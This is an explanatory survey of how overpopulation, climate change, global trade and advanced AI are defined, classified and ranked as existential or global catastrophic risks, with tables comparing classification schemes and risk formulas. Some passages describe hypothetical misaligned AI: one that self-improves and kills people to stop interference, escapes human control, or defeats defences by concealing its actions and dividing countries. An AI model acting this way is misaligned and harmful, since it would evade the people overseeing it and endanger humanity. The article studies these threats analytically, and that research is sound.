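# Overpopulation, climate change, global trade and advanced AI as existential risks: how they are defined, classified and ranked

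## The four worries and the terms used to compare them

Lists of threats to humanity often include overpopulation, climate change, worldwide trade and travel, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people often call all four existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many researchers apply the term to only one or two of the four and call the rest global catastrophic risks, a looser term for risks of serious harm on a world scale, recoverable or not. So when two rankings of these threats disagree, it is often hard to tell whether the rankers expect different outcomes or disagree about which outcomes would count as existential.

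The four worries are also different kinds of thing. Population is a quantity, the number of people alive. Climate change is a physical process. Trade and travel form a network that carries food, money and germs. Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, is a technology that, unlike the other three, may come to act on its own. Asking which is the most dangerous is a bit like asking whether a car crash was caused more by the number of cars, the rain, the road layout or the driver. The question may have an answer, but only after someone has specified what to compare.

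### How each came to look like a threat

Population is the oldest worry. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that an unchecked population multiplies while its food supply grows only by steady additions, so hunger and disease eventually limit its size. The modern alarm followed the population boom after the Second World War. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, pick out *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, an organisation of scientists, economists and officials. Its modellers simulated the world as a single system and concluded that, on unchanged trends, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. The fear has since weakened. ÓhÉigeartaigh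 (2025), in the review *Extinction of the human species*, contrasts it with research suggesting that world population will peak and start to fall this century.

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out the basic principles of climate change, and he later told general readers that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth's surface by 4 degrees. In 1981 James Hansen's team predicted in *Science* that the warming would stand out from natural variation by the end of the century. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and Beard and Bronson date the scientific consensus that the warming was real to the 1980s. The claim that it threatens humanity as a whole goes further and is much less settled. One marker of that claim came in 2007, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* formally made climate change a factor in setting its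 Doomsday Clock, the magazine's symbol of how close people are to destroying their world.

The worry about global trade and travel has no founding figure comparable to Malthus on population or Arrhenius on climate. Students of globalisation worry that a local failure in a bank, port or harvest can spread through connections until a whole system fails, but few describe the network itself as a threat to the species. Writers on existential risk mostly treat trade and travel as making other risks worse. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, mentions travel, the food trade and city life under natural disease, because they let a new infection reach much of the world quickly.

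The idea that machines might wipe out humanity is older than the computer. Beard and Bronson trace it to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863). In Bostrom's version, people ask a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to do it. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but did not mention climate or population. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) polled 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a one-in-ten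 chance of catastrophe within five years, though "catastrophe" there means something far smaller than extinction. In a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the MIT researcher Neil Thompson called the result "incredibly worrisome" and said that risks at that level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

### How the field formed

Nuclear weapons first led scientists to take seriously the possibility that people might cause human extinction. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Beard and Bronson consider Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) the first non-fiction book to classify the full range of ways humanity could end. Bostrom's 2002 paper then grouped these under one definition, and the British astronomer Martin Rees brought the subject to a wide readership with *Our Final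 Century* (2003). Research institutes followed, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the definition, and *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) is the best-known book on the subject.

Rees put the odds that present civilisation survives to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty. Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, so someone could accept that figure and still think extinction very unlikely. The figure is therefore not comparable with estimates of the chance of human extinction.

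### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom first classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal, in which a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

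Bostrom classifies even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He also lists moderate warming as endurable, but he lists a runaway process like the one that may have happened on Venus as a possible cause of extinction. Whether climate change is an existential risk under his scheme therefore depends on how much the climate changes.

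Bostrom also defines risk by the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later knowledge showed that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people running it could not yet rule that out. This definition matters most for AI, which has no track record, and it means that a threat can rise or fall in a ranking just because people learn more about it.

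The 2013 version specifies that extinction must be "premature" and that the potential at stake is for "desirable future development". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the first change is needed. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction itself cannot be the catastrophe. The second change brings in a value judgement, because people have to decide what development is desirable before they can say that humanity has lost the potential for it.

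Ord defines an existential risk more briefly, as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorts the ways of losing that potential by the kind of world that gets locked in: one without humans, one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one whose civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. He does not count new dark ages, terrible as they would be, because people could recover from them.

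Bostrom and Ord both include more than *Homo sapiens* in their definitions. Bostrom says "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he sees no reason why a biological species should mark the boundary of what people value. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* includes the passage in which Ord extends "humanity" to any new moral agents that humans give rise to. This hardly matters for population, climate and trade, but it does for AI. Greaves points out that replacing humans with machines need not count as an existential catastrophe on an impartial view, provided the machines had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. A reader who cares about human beings in particular may well find this repellent, and will want a different definition.

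Many people use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction. The Cambridge centre described an existential risk on its website as one that threatens "the existence of our entire species", and *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes this as the more common usage. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats the two terms as interchangeable in his review. The narrow usage is easier to apply, but it excludes collapse and lock-in, the two outcomes through which threats that cannot kill everyone might still qualify.

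The word "permanent" makes those two outcomes hard to identify. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world. An observer shortly afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but she could not know that it was one, because the regime might fall in fifty years. If the definition depends on how things actually turn out, nobody can apply it in time. It would also cover some strange cases. Helping a stranger across the road might, through an unforeseeable chain of births, lead to a dictatorship a century later, and the good deed would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves leans towards defining the catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which is the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. That makes the definition usable, but it also makes every claim of existential catastrophe, except one of outright extinction,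 partly a forecast about future centuries.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that Bostrom sets the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom does say that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. But labels affect what people pay attention to, and a ranking that covers only existential risks leaves out most of the disasters that historians write about.

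### Thresholds for global catastrophe

The term "global catastrophic risk" was meant to cover those disasters, but definitions of "catastrophic" differ by a factor of several hundred. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a book on the subject, propose that a disaster qualifies if it kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars. The Global Challenges Foundation, which publishes reports on such risks, uses 10% of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people, or 80 times the first figure. The threshold is lower in the study by Saeri and colleagues, where experts rated harm on a five-point scale whose top point, "catastrophic", began at 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars of loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

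Under these definitions, a harm can qualify by deaths or by dollars, so a financial crash that killed nobody could meet either one. Read as an exchange rate, which presumably nobody intended, the first threshold equates one death with a million dollars of damage, and the MIT one equates it with a hundred thousand. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent, since a lasting authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. They also concede that the experts may have pictured different harms when they gave their ratings. The money clause can decide whether a trade risk qualifies, because a breakdown of world commerce would reach the dollar threshold long before the death threshold.

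### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Thresholds measure a disaster's effects. Disaster researchers also have terms for how a disaster comes about, and Beard and Bronson note that people who study existential risk have begun to apply lessons from disaster research.

A hazard is the thing that does the damage, such as ice on a pavement. The exposure is the people who walk there. The vulnerability is whatever turns a slip into a serious injury, such as worn soles, brittle bones or a long wait for an ambulance. The town council can reduce the hazard by gritting the pavement, the exposure by closing it, or the vulnerability by putting up a handrail. On a world scale, the hazard might be a pathogen or a heatwave, the exposure the people and systems it can reach, and the vulnerability the features of a society that turn it into a disaster.

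These terms fit some of the four worries better than others. Climate change creates hazards, while population growth mostly increases exposure. Trade and travel spread hazards to people who would otherwise be out of reach. Trade also makes countries depend on distant harvests, though it lets them buy food when their own crops fail. AI is the hardest to fit, because a system acting against people's interests would be a hazard that could adapt to defences.

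Historical evidence is also least useful for judging vulnerability. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, which they derived from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. But Ice Age hunters did not depend on power grids, and Seth Baum, another researcher in the field, objects that the estimate ignores how natural threats would interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation.

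### Ninety-nine per cent and a hundred

Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes a thought experiment that the British philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

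Parfit considers the second step the greater loss because it also ends humanity's future. At today's population, the first step kills about 7.9 billion people and the second about 80 million more. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history would be lost with the last 1%. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, living about a century each, would add up to 10<sup>16</sup> lives over a billion years, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

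Invented numbers can show the effect on a ranking. Suppose one threat has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everybody, and another is certain to kill 50 million people and then pass. Among people now alive, the first has an expected toll of about 8 million, so the second is about six times worse. Counting the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as well reverses the ranking and makes the first about 200,000 times worse, although the threats themselves are the same.

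Whether to add those lives is a moral question, and Bostrom states his assumptions: lives usually have positive value, that value adds up, and it does not matter when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. Greaves calls this position totalist, and it implies that premature extinction is enormously bad. The case is much less clear on a "person-affecting" view, roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, since people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Views that give relief of suffering strong priority over happiness are also less likely to support the conclusion that extinction is so bad. A few writers think extinction would be a net gain because of what humans do to other animals. But rejecting totalism does not by itself settle the matter, since some philosophers, Greaves notes, have explored ways to reach Parfit's conclusion without it.

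Parfit's gap also depends on the surviving 1% recovering. If they never do, most of the future is lost in the second outcome too, and Bostrom and Ord would both call that war an existential catastrophe. Their main criterion is whether the loss is permanent, whatever the death toll. Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, and he asks anyone who claims otherwise to explain why they would not. In an earlier paper, he gives one possible reason, which is that the first industrial societies used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, though he adds that surviving technical knowledge would help.

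### One famine, several verdicts

Suppose harvests fail in several of the main grain-growing regions at once and a tenth of humanity starves. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 17 million and 100 million people by ÓhÉigeartaigh's figures, is a useful second example because it really happened.

| Definition | Influenza of 1918 | Famine that kills a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm, Saeri and colleagues (1 million deaths) | passes | passes, about 800 times over |
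| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Ćirković (10 million deaths) | passes | passes, about 80 times over |
| Global catastrophe, Global Challenges Foundation (10% of humanity) | fails, at 1–5% | exactly on the line |
| Existential catastrophe, Bostrom and Ord | fails | fails, unless the loss is permanent |
| Human extinction | fails | fails |

The famine would be far deadlier than any war on record, but on Bostrom's grid it would fall in the same category as the thinning of the ozone layer. It could be classed as existential instead in either of two ways. First, it might result from warming so extreme that the Earth could never again feed more than a small part of its present population. Greaves's broad notion of existential catastrophe would cover that case, even if humanity lasted as long as it would have otherwise. Second, the famine might set off wars and a collapse of states that proved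 unrecoverable. Anyone who makes the second claim has to explain why the more than 7 billion survivors would never rebuild.

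## Sorting threats by mechanism

Definitions of existential risk classify a disaster by its outcome. But a famine that kills a tenth of humanity could start with a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease, and a government would need different measures to prevent the famine in each case. Several groups of researchers have therefore classified threats by mechanism: what starts the damage, how it spreads around the world and why nobody stops it.

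### Systems, spread and failure

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) covers any catastrophe that could kill a large part of humanity, whether or not people recover from it. It describes each by three components: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and a failure to prevent or mitigate it. In the paper's example, an asteroid hits the Earth because nobody has the technology to deflect it. The impact throws up dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food supply.

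A critical system is one whose disturbance could greatly reduce "humanity's ability to survive in its current form". Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in seven groups, starting with the most basic. Physical systems provide things like steady sunlight, and biogeochemical systems include the water and carbon cycles. The next three groups concern the body. Radiation damages cells, a lung infection damages organs (the anatomical group), and extreme heat can overwhelm the whole organism. The highest two groups are ecological systems, such as food chains, and sociotechnological systems, such as farming, hospitals and power grids. Nobody can live without the lower systems, while the higher ones keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks.

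Harm can spread in three main ways. Some spreads through natural global processes, as dust does through the air. Some travels through human networks such as airports and the internet. The rest comes from replicators, which are things that copy themselves, such as germs, computer worms and even ideologies. These mechanisms can combine, as in a modern pandemic, where a replicator moves through a human network.

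Avin and colleagues sort failures of prevention into four levels. At the individual level, an official may think only about this year. At the interpersonal level, committee members may talk each other out of their doubts. As an example of institutional failure, Avin and colleagues cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised the industry were also responsible for promoting it. Beyond the institutional level, unresolved conflicts between countries can stop them from cooperating or sharing the costs.

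They then chart eight scenarios by the systems affected and the way the harm spreads. The eight are asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and a "termination shock", in which people abruptly stop a project that had been artificially cooling the planet. The chart makes shared weak points easy to see. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all three. Someone who studied only one of these threats might not think such a food source worth the money.

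The chart leaves out the third component, the failure to prevent the harm, because including it would split the scenarios too finely. For example, "natural pandemic" is a single entry, though a government would respond differently to an outbreak that underfunded vets missed than to one that escaped from a laboratory. The chart also gives no probabilities. Avin and colleagues warn that a measure does not deserve higher priority just because it helps against several risks, since its cost and effectiveness and the likelihood of each risk also matter.

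### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) write in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that unprecedented and harmful things happen all the time, but almost none could kill everyone because there are three layers of defence. The first is prevention, as people usually avoid or discourage things that hurt them. The second is response, when people try to contain harm that prevention didn't stop. The third is resilience. If containment fails, some people may survive because they live in isolated places, work on submarines or have years of stored food.

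Each threat belongs to one class at each layer, according to how it gets through.

| Layer | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Natural: no people involved | An asteroid |
| Prevention | Unseen: a few people cause it, unaware of the harm | A physics experiment with an effect nobody expected |
| Prevention | Accident: a few people cause it, having foreseen but not intended the harm | A nuclear war started by a faulty warning system |
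| Prevention | Malicious: a few people intend the harm | Terrorists releasing an engineered virus |
| Prevention | Latent: many people cause it, unaware of the harm | The use of asbestos before its dangers were known |
| Prevention | Commons: many people know of the harm and carry on | Countries failing to agree on cutting emissions |
| Prevention | Conflict: many people intend the harm | A world war |
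| Response | Large: already global before anyone can respond | An asteroid |
| Response | Leverage: grows in a few huge steps | A launch order given by a handful of people |
| Response | Cascading: grows in many moderate steps | An epidemic |
| Resilience | Ubiquity: reaches everywhere people could live | A gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet |
| Resilience | Vector: people carry it with them | A deadly virus with a long incubation period |
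| Resilience | Agency: someone sets out to reach everybody | A hostile machine intelligence |
| Resilience | Habitat: the environment can no longer support people | Many years without harvests |
| Resilience | Capability: society permanently loses an ability it needs | A collapse after which some later disaster finishes off the survivors |

"A few people" here means fewer than some threshold between a hundred thousand and a million. Most plausible threats fall well above or below that threshold, because they require either a small group, such as a company or a military unit, or most of a major country.

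The classes are useful because they suggest remedies. A self-sufficient refuge could protect people from a virus that travellers carry, but it would be little use against something that reaches everywhere. An early response to an epidemic may achieve far more than a late one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. In *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms*, Aird judges this classification probably the most useful of its kind.

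A threat can change class as people learn more. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk for decades because people did not know it would change the climate. Now that they know, it is a commons risk because they fail to act together, although it could still be partly latent if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected.

### Multiplying the layers

A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express its probability as a product:

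*p = c × g × e*

Here the factor *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe within some period, say by 2100. If that happens, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global. If it does become global, *e* is the chance that it ends in extinction.

A hypothetical threat might have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and a 1% chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone or leaves survivors who later die out. The probability of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one of the three probabilities lowers this to 1 in 10,000, whether that means cutting the first by ten percentage points, the second by five, or the third by half a point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve most often for their money, not how many percentage points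 they can remove.

For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and there is little anyone can do to lower it, so the money should go to prevention and resilience. For most other threats, planners with a large enough budget will usually spread it across all three layers, because once they use up the cheap improvements in one, they find better value in another.

The result in this example depends heavily on the last factor. If *e* were 10% instead of 1%, the result would be 1 in 500, ten times higher. Two people who agree on the chance of a worldwide famine could therefore still differ tenfold on the chance of extinction from it. The last factor also has the least evidence behind it, because no global catastrophe has ever wiped out humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that it is unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation are as causes of human extinction, though he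 thinks their other consequences easily justify trying to prevent them.

The time limit also means the formula can miss slow extinctions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say a capability risk might take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction. If a planner calculates *p* for the years up to 2100, a collapse in 2080 that causes extinction in 2900 adds nothing to it. A permanent dictatorship also adds nothing, because the formula counts only extinction. Ord and Bostrom would count both as existential catastrophes.

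Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave interactions out of the calculation. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the search for a treatment, but they might also happen to hinder terrorists. One disaster can weaken the defences against another. Before two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history, a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the Tenerife airport, which became so crowded that planes could not keep to separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken the defences in this way "risk factors", and leave open whether it is better to work on these or on particular threats.

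### Starting from the weak points

Liu, Lauta and Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018) that researchers have concentrated too much on spectacular hazards. They express existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, three terms borrowed from disaster research. They worry that governments will pay for a technical fix, such as more vaccine factories, and consider the problem dealt with while society remains just as fragile.

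They sort vulnerabilities into four types, three of which correspond to legal ideas of fault:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, like the need for food, water and air.
- Passive vulnerabilities come from omission. They may be built (no asteroid defence), institutional (no effective global body to manage a crisis) or cultural (a public that laughs off disaster scenarios).
- Active vulnerabilities come from negligence in what people do, and divide in the same way. Examples are security flaws in computer chips used all over the world, bureaucracies with perverse incentives, and a distrust of government that hampers disaster relief.
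- Intentional vulnerabilities are ones that people keep on purpose. A country that plans to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack accepts a higher risk of accidental war in order to deter its enemies.

Exposure also has four types: ontological, indirect, direct and intentional. Living on a planet with supervolcanoes is ontological exposure, and keeping nuclear or biological weapons is intentional exposure. Indirect and direct exposures fall between these two and are side effects of things people do for other reasons. Each can affect either society or nature. Liu and colleagues class nuclear power as an indirect exposure of society and war as a direct one. For nature, they class overfishing as indirect and deforestation as direct, though it is hard to see why they treat the two differently.

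Liu and colleagues mainly argue that a hazard need not be existential in itself. A minor shock might bring down a fragile civilisation, much as one more grain of sand can make a sandcastle collapse, a comparison they quote from the historian Niall Ferguson. They cite research on past civilisations, some of which fell quite suddenly after long periods of apparent stability. But people survived those collapses, and other societies carried on elsewhere. Liu and colleagues reply that the world's once separate civilisations have merged into one. That is a good reason to think a modern collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, and a recoverable collapse would not be existential under Bostrom's definition.

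The approach is most useful for finding things that governments can change without knowing which disaster will come next. It also accounts for the good reasons people often have to accept danger. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe. But the formula can't be used to calculate risk, because Liu and colleagues give no scale for any of its three terms. They list ageing, handshakes and flawed computer chips as vulnerabilities, with no way to tell which matter most. They concede that the extra complexity makes it harder to decide what to do.

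### The four worries in each scheme

None of the three papers fully classifies all four worries. In the table below, italics mark placements inferred from a scheme's definitions, and the rest come from the papers.

| Worry | Avin and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | *Disturbs the water and carbon cycles, then food; spreads by natural processes; countries fail to cooperate* | Latent or commons; *cascading; habitat* | Indirect exposure of nature; failure to coordinate is an active institutional vulnerability |
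| Population | No class; growth makes natural pandemics and ecosystem collapse more likely | No class; *overuse of resources would be a commons risk, then habitat* | Norms favouring high fertility are an active cultural vulnerability; growing demand for resources increases the exposure of nature |
| Trade and travel | Human networks that spread harm | No class; interdependence may weaken resilience; *travel spreads vector risks* | Active vulnerabilities, both institutional (dependence on markets) and cultural (travel networks); shared infrastructure is an exposure |
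| Advanced AI | Weaponised AI is one of the eight scenarios; *spreads through digital networks* | Unseen; leverage or cascading; agency | Misaligned AI is an intentional vulnerability; AI is also an indirect exposure of society |

The schemes treat trade and travel mainly as ways for harm to spread, and none treats them as threats in their own right. But much of the food supply, one of Avin's critical systems, depends on trade. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world would best withstand a global catastrophe, lists geographic isolation and self-sufficiency among the most common advantages. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, yet even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. Cutting off trade and travel would therefore protect people from some disasters but make others harder to survive.

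Two of the schemes have no separate category for population. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention birth rates under habitat risk, but they are worried about an environmental change that leaves people with too few children. Liu and colleagues come closest to the traditional fear of overpopulation, but they class a set of social norms as the vulnerability and do not say how many people would be too many. The lack of a category is only weak evidence that population growth is harmless. A classification of mechanisms describes how damage starts and spreads, so a quantity like population will nearly always appear as something that makes another problem worse.

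The eight scenarios that Avin and colleagues chart include climate change only indirectly, through ecosystem collapse and the termination shock. They describe their list as far from comprehensive, so the omission means little. Their scheme can describe climate change quite well, but the description involves several systems and several kinds of failure, whereas an asteroid can be described in a sentence.

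These classifications cannot show which of the four is most dangerous. A threat may appear in several categories just because it is broadly defined, and one that appears in none may still matter a great deal. The product formula could produce a ranking if someone supplied the probabilities, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not estimate them for the threats they classify or discuss how to divide money between threats.

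### Threats that respond to countermeasures

Most of the hazards in these schemes are passive, in the sense that they cannot learn of our precautions and plan around them. An asteroid does not change course because someone has built a telescope. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it cannot read the plan for distributing the drug. A hostile AI might be able to, but so might a terrorist or an enemy general, so the difficulty is older than AI.

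Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make some allowance for this with their agency class, in which someone trying to kill everybody could anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them. The first layer also has two classes for deliberate harm, malicious and conflict, but these cover only what people intend, not whether they can anticipate a defence. An intelligent opponent could interfere with the earlier layers too, for example by hiding what it was doing or by setting countries against each other so that they could not organise a response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do list concealment and obstacles to cooperation among the things that help damage to cascade, but their example of concealment is a germ that goes unnoticed because it has a long incubation period, not because anyone is deliberately hiding it.

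This makes the product formula harder to use, although the arithmetic is still correct. Sealed refuges that would halve *e* for a pandemic might make no difference against an AI system that knew where they were. People's record of surviving plagues and famines is also a poor basis for estimating *e* for AI. By definition, *e* applies only once prevention and response have failed, and a system that had defeated both would probably be good at defeating resilience too.

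Avin and colleagues' scheme has a different gap. It locates every failure of prevention in people and institutions, so it has no obvious place for a threat that itself causes prevention to fail. The AI scenario on their chart is weaponised AI, which suggests that a human user chooses the target. They mention accidents involving advanced AI elsewhere in the paper but do not chart them.

Liu and colleagues have trouble classifying AI. They list misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with people's interests, as an intentional vulnerability, in the same category as a policy of launching missiles on warning. But generals choose that policy knowing the danger, while a company that builds a misaligned system has presumably made a mistake. Their examples of less advanced AI are more convincing. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government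 control its population, or make nuclear war more likely by revealing where a rival's weapons are hidden. A single label for "AI" conceals the fact that the same technology could reduce one risk while increasing others.

The label "unseen" also fits poorly now. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues applied it to a scenario in which an AI system unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They chose it because nobody then knew of a machine-learning method that could produce such behaviour. Leading technologists have since warned publicly about extinction from AI. If developers foresee the danger and continue without intending harm, "accident" seems to fit better.

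Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers finer distinctions for AI alone. He describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do
- whether the source is a human, an AI or both
- whether one agent is involved or several
- whether the harm follows a simple causal path or emerges from a complex system
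- whether it stays with those involved or falls on outsiders
- whether it is an immediate effect or a later consequence

For instance, an attack with a biological weapon developed with an AI's help counts as intentional, with a human source and a competent AI. This clearly separates it from an AI system that escapes human control, which Avin's heading of weaponised AI does not cover. But none of the seven dimensions covers whether a threat can adapt when people try to stop it, so a static weapon and an intelligent opponent could still get the same description.

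## Sorting threats by timescale and reversibility

Classifying threats by mechanism covers how damage starts and spreads but leaves out time, which affects rankings in two ways. The probability of a catastrophe depends on the period considered, and a catastrophe counts as existential only if the loss is permanent.

### When, how fast and for how long

Someone who calls a threat "long-term" may mean that the harm will begin in the distant future, that it will unfold slowly, or that the danger will last a long time. A threat can have one of these features without the others. A large asteroid could hit the Earth next year or in a million years, the impact could ruin harvests within months, and the danger will last for as long as such objects cross the Earth's path.

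| Worry | When serious harm could begin | How fast it unfolds | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | It has begun | Over decades | Centuries or longer |
| Population | When demand outruns food and resources | Over generations | For decades after birth rates fall |
| Trade and travel | At any time | In days or weeks | As long as the connections exist |
| Advanced AI | Late 2020s to mid-century, on current forecasts | Disputed: months to decades | Disputed: a brief transition, or as long as the systems run |

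Climate change and population growth both have a lot of inertia. Some of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for thousands of years, so the warming persists for centuries after emissions stop. A population with many young people keeps growing for decades after couples start having only about two children each, because so many future parents are already alive. This effect, which demographers call momentum, wears off within a few generations, much sooner than the warming does.

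Shocks that travel through trade and transport networks leave far less time to react. An infected passenger can cross the world in a day, and a bank failure can affect foreign markets within hours.

With AI, people disagree even about when the danger could begin. Forecasts published in 2026 range from the late 2020s (AI Futures Project) to about mid-century (Forecasting Research Institute). How fast AI would advance after that is just as uncertain. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project expects that, if nothing slows developers down, it will take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that clearly outperforms the best specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Experts surveyed in 2014 were less sure. Their median estimates, reported in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese,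 2022), were a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would within thirty.

The pace of AI progress would also affect who ends up with power. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, explains that when progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI starts to improve itself and progress accelerates sharply, the leader could end up effectively many years ahead. Slower progress would also give governments time to see the danger in existing systems instead of extrapolating.

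### State risks and transition risks

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and that Ord calls step risks transition risks. People face a state risk for as long as they remain in some condition, and a transition risk once, when they go through a change. Living on a flood plain is a state risk, because every extra year adds to the chance of a flood. Wading across a swollen river is a transition risk, and waiting for the water to fall may reduce it.

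Suppose a state risk has a constant chance *h* of causing a catastrophe in any one year, provided none has happened yet. Statisticians call *h* the hazard rate, which is a different use of "hazard" from the pathogens and heatwaves of disaster research. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in those years is therefore:

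*1 − (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>*

Ranking a state risk against a transition risk means little without a stated period. A state risk with an annual hazard of 0.01% adds up to about 1% over a century, 9.5% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand. A single transition with a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe is about five times as dangerous over a century. The state risk catches up after about 513 years and is nearly twice as large over a thousand.

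The two kinds of risk also interact. If a successful transition would end the state risk, perhaps because advanced AI would help people prevent nuclear war, then delaying the transition by ten years adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk through extra exposure. If safety work during those years cuts the transition risk from 5% to 4%, the delay removes about ten times as much risk as it adds. It breaks even if the transition risk falls only to about 4.9%. If nobody does any useful safety work, the delay slightly increases total risk. If the transition would not have ended the state risk, the delay adds no risk in this simple model.

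*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a general rule from a 2021 model by Binder for when to go ahead. Waiting is better as long as each year of work raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger percentage than the background risk takes away, and the best time to go ahead is when the two percentages are equal.

### Two estimates of what delay is worth

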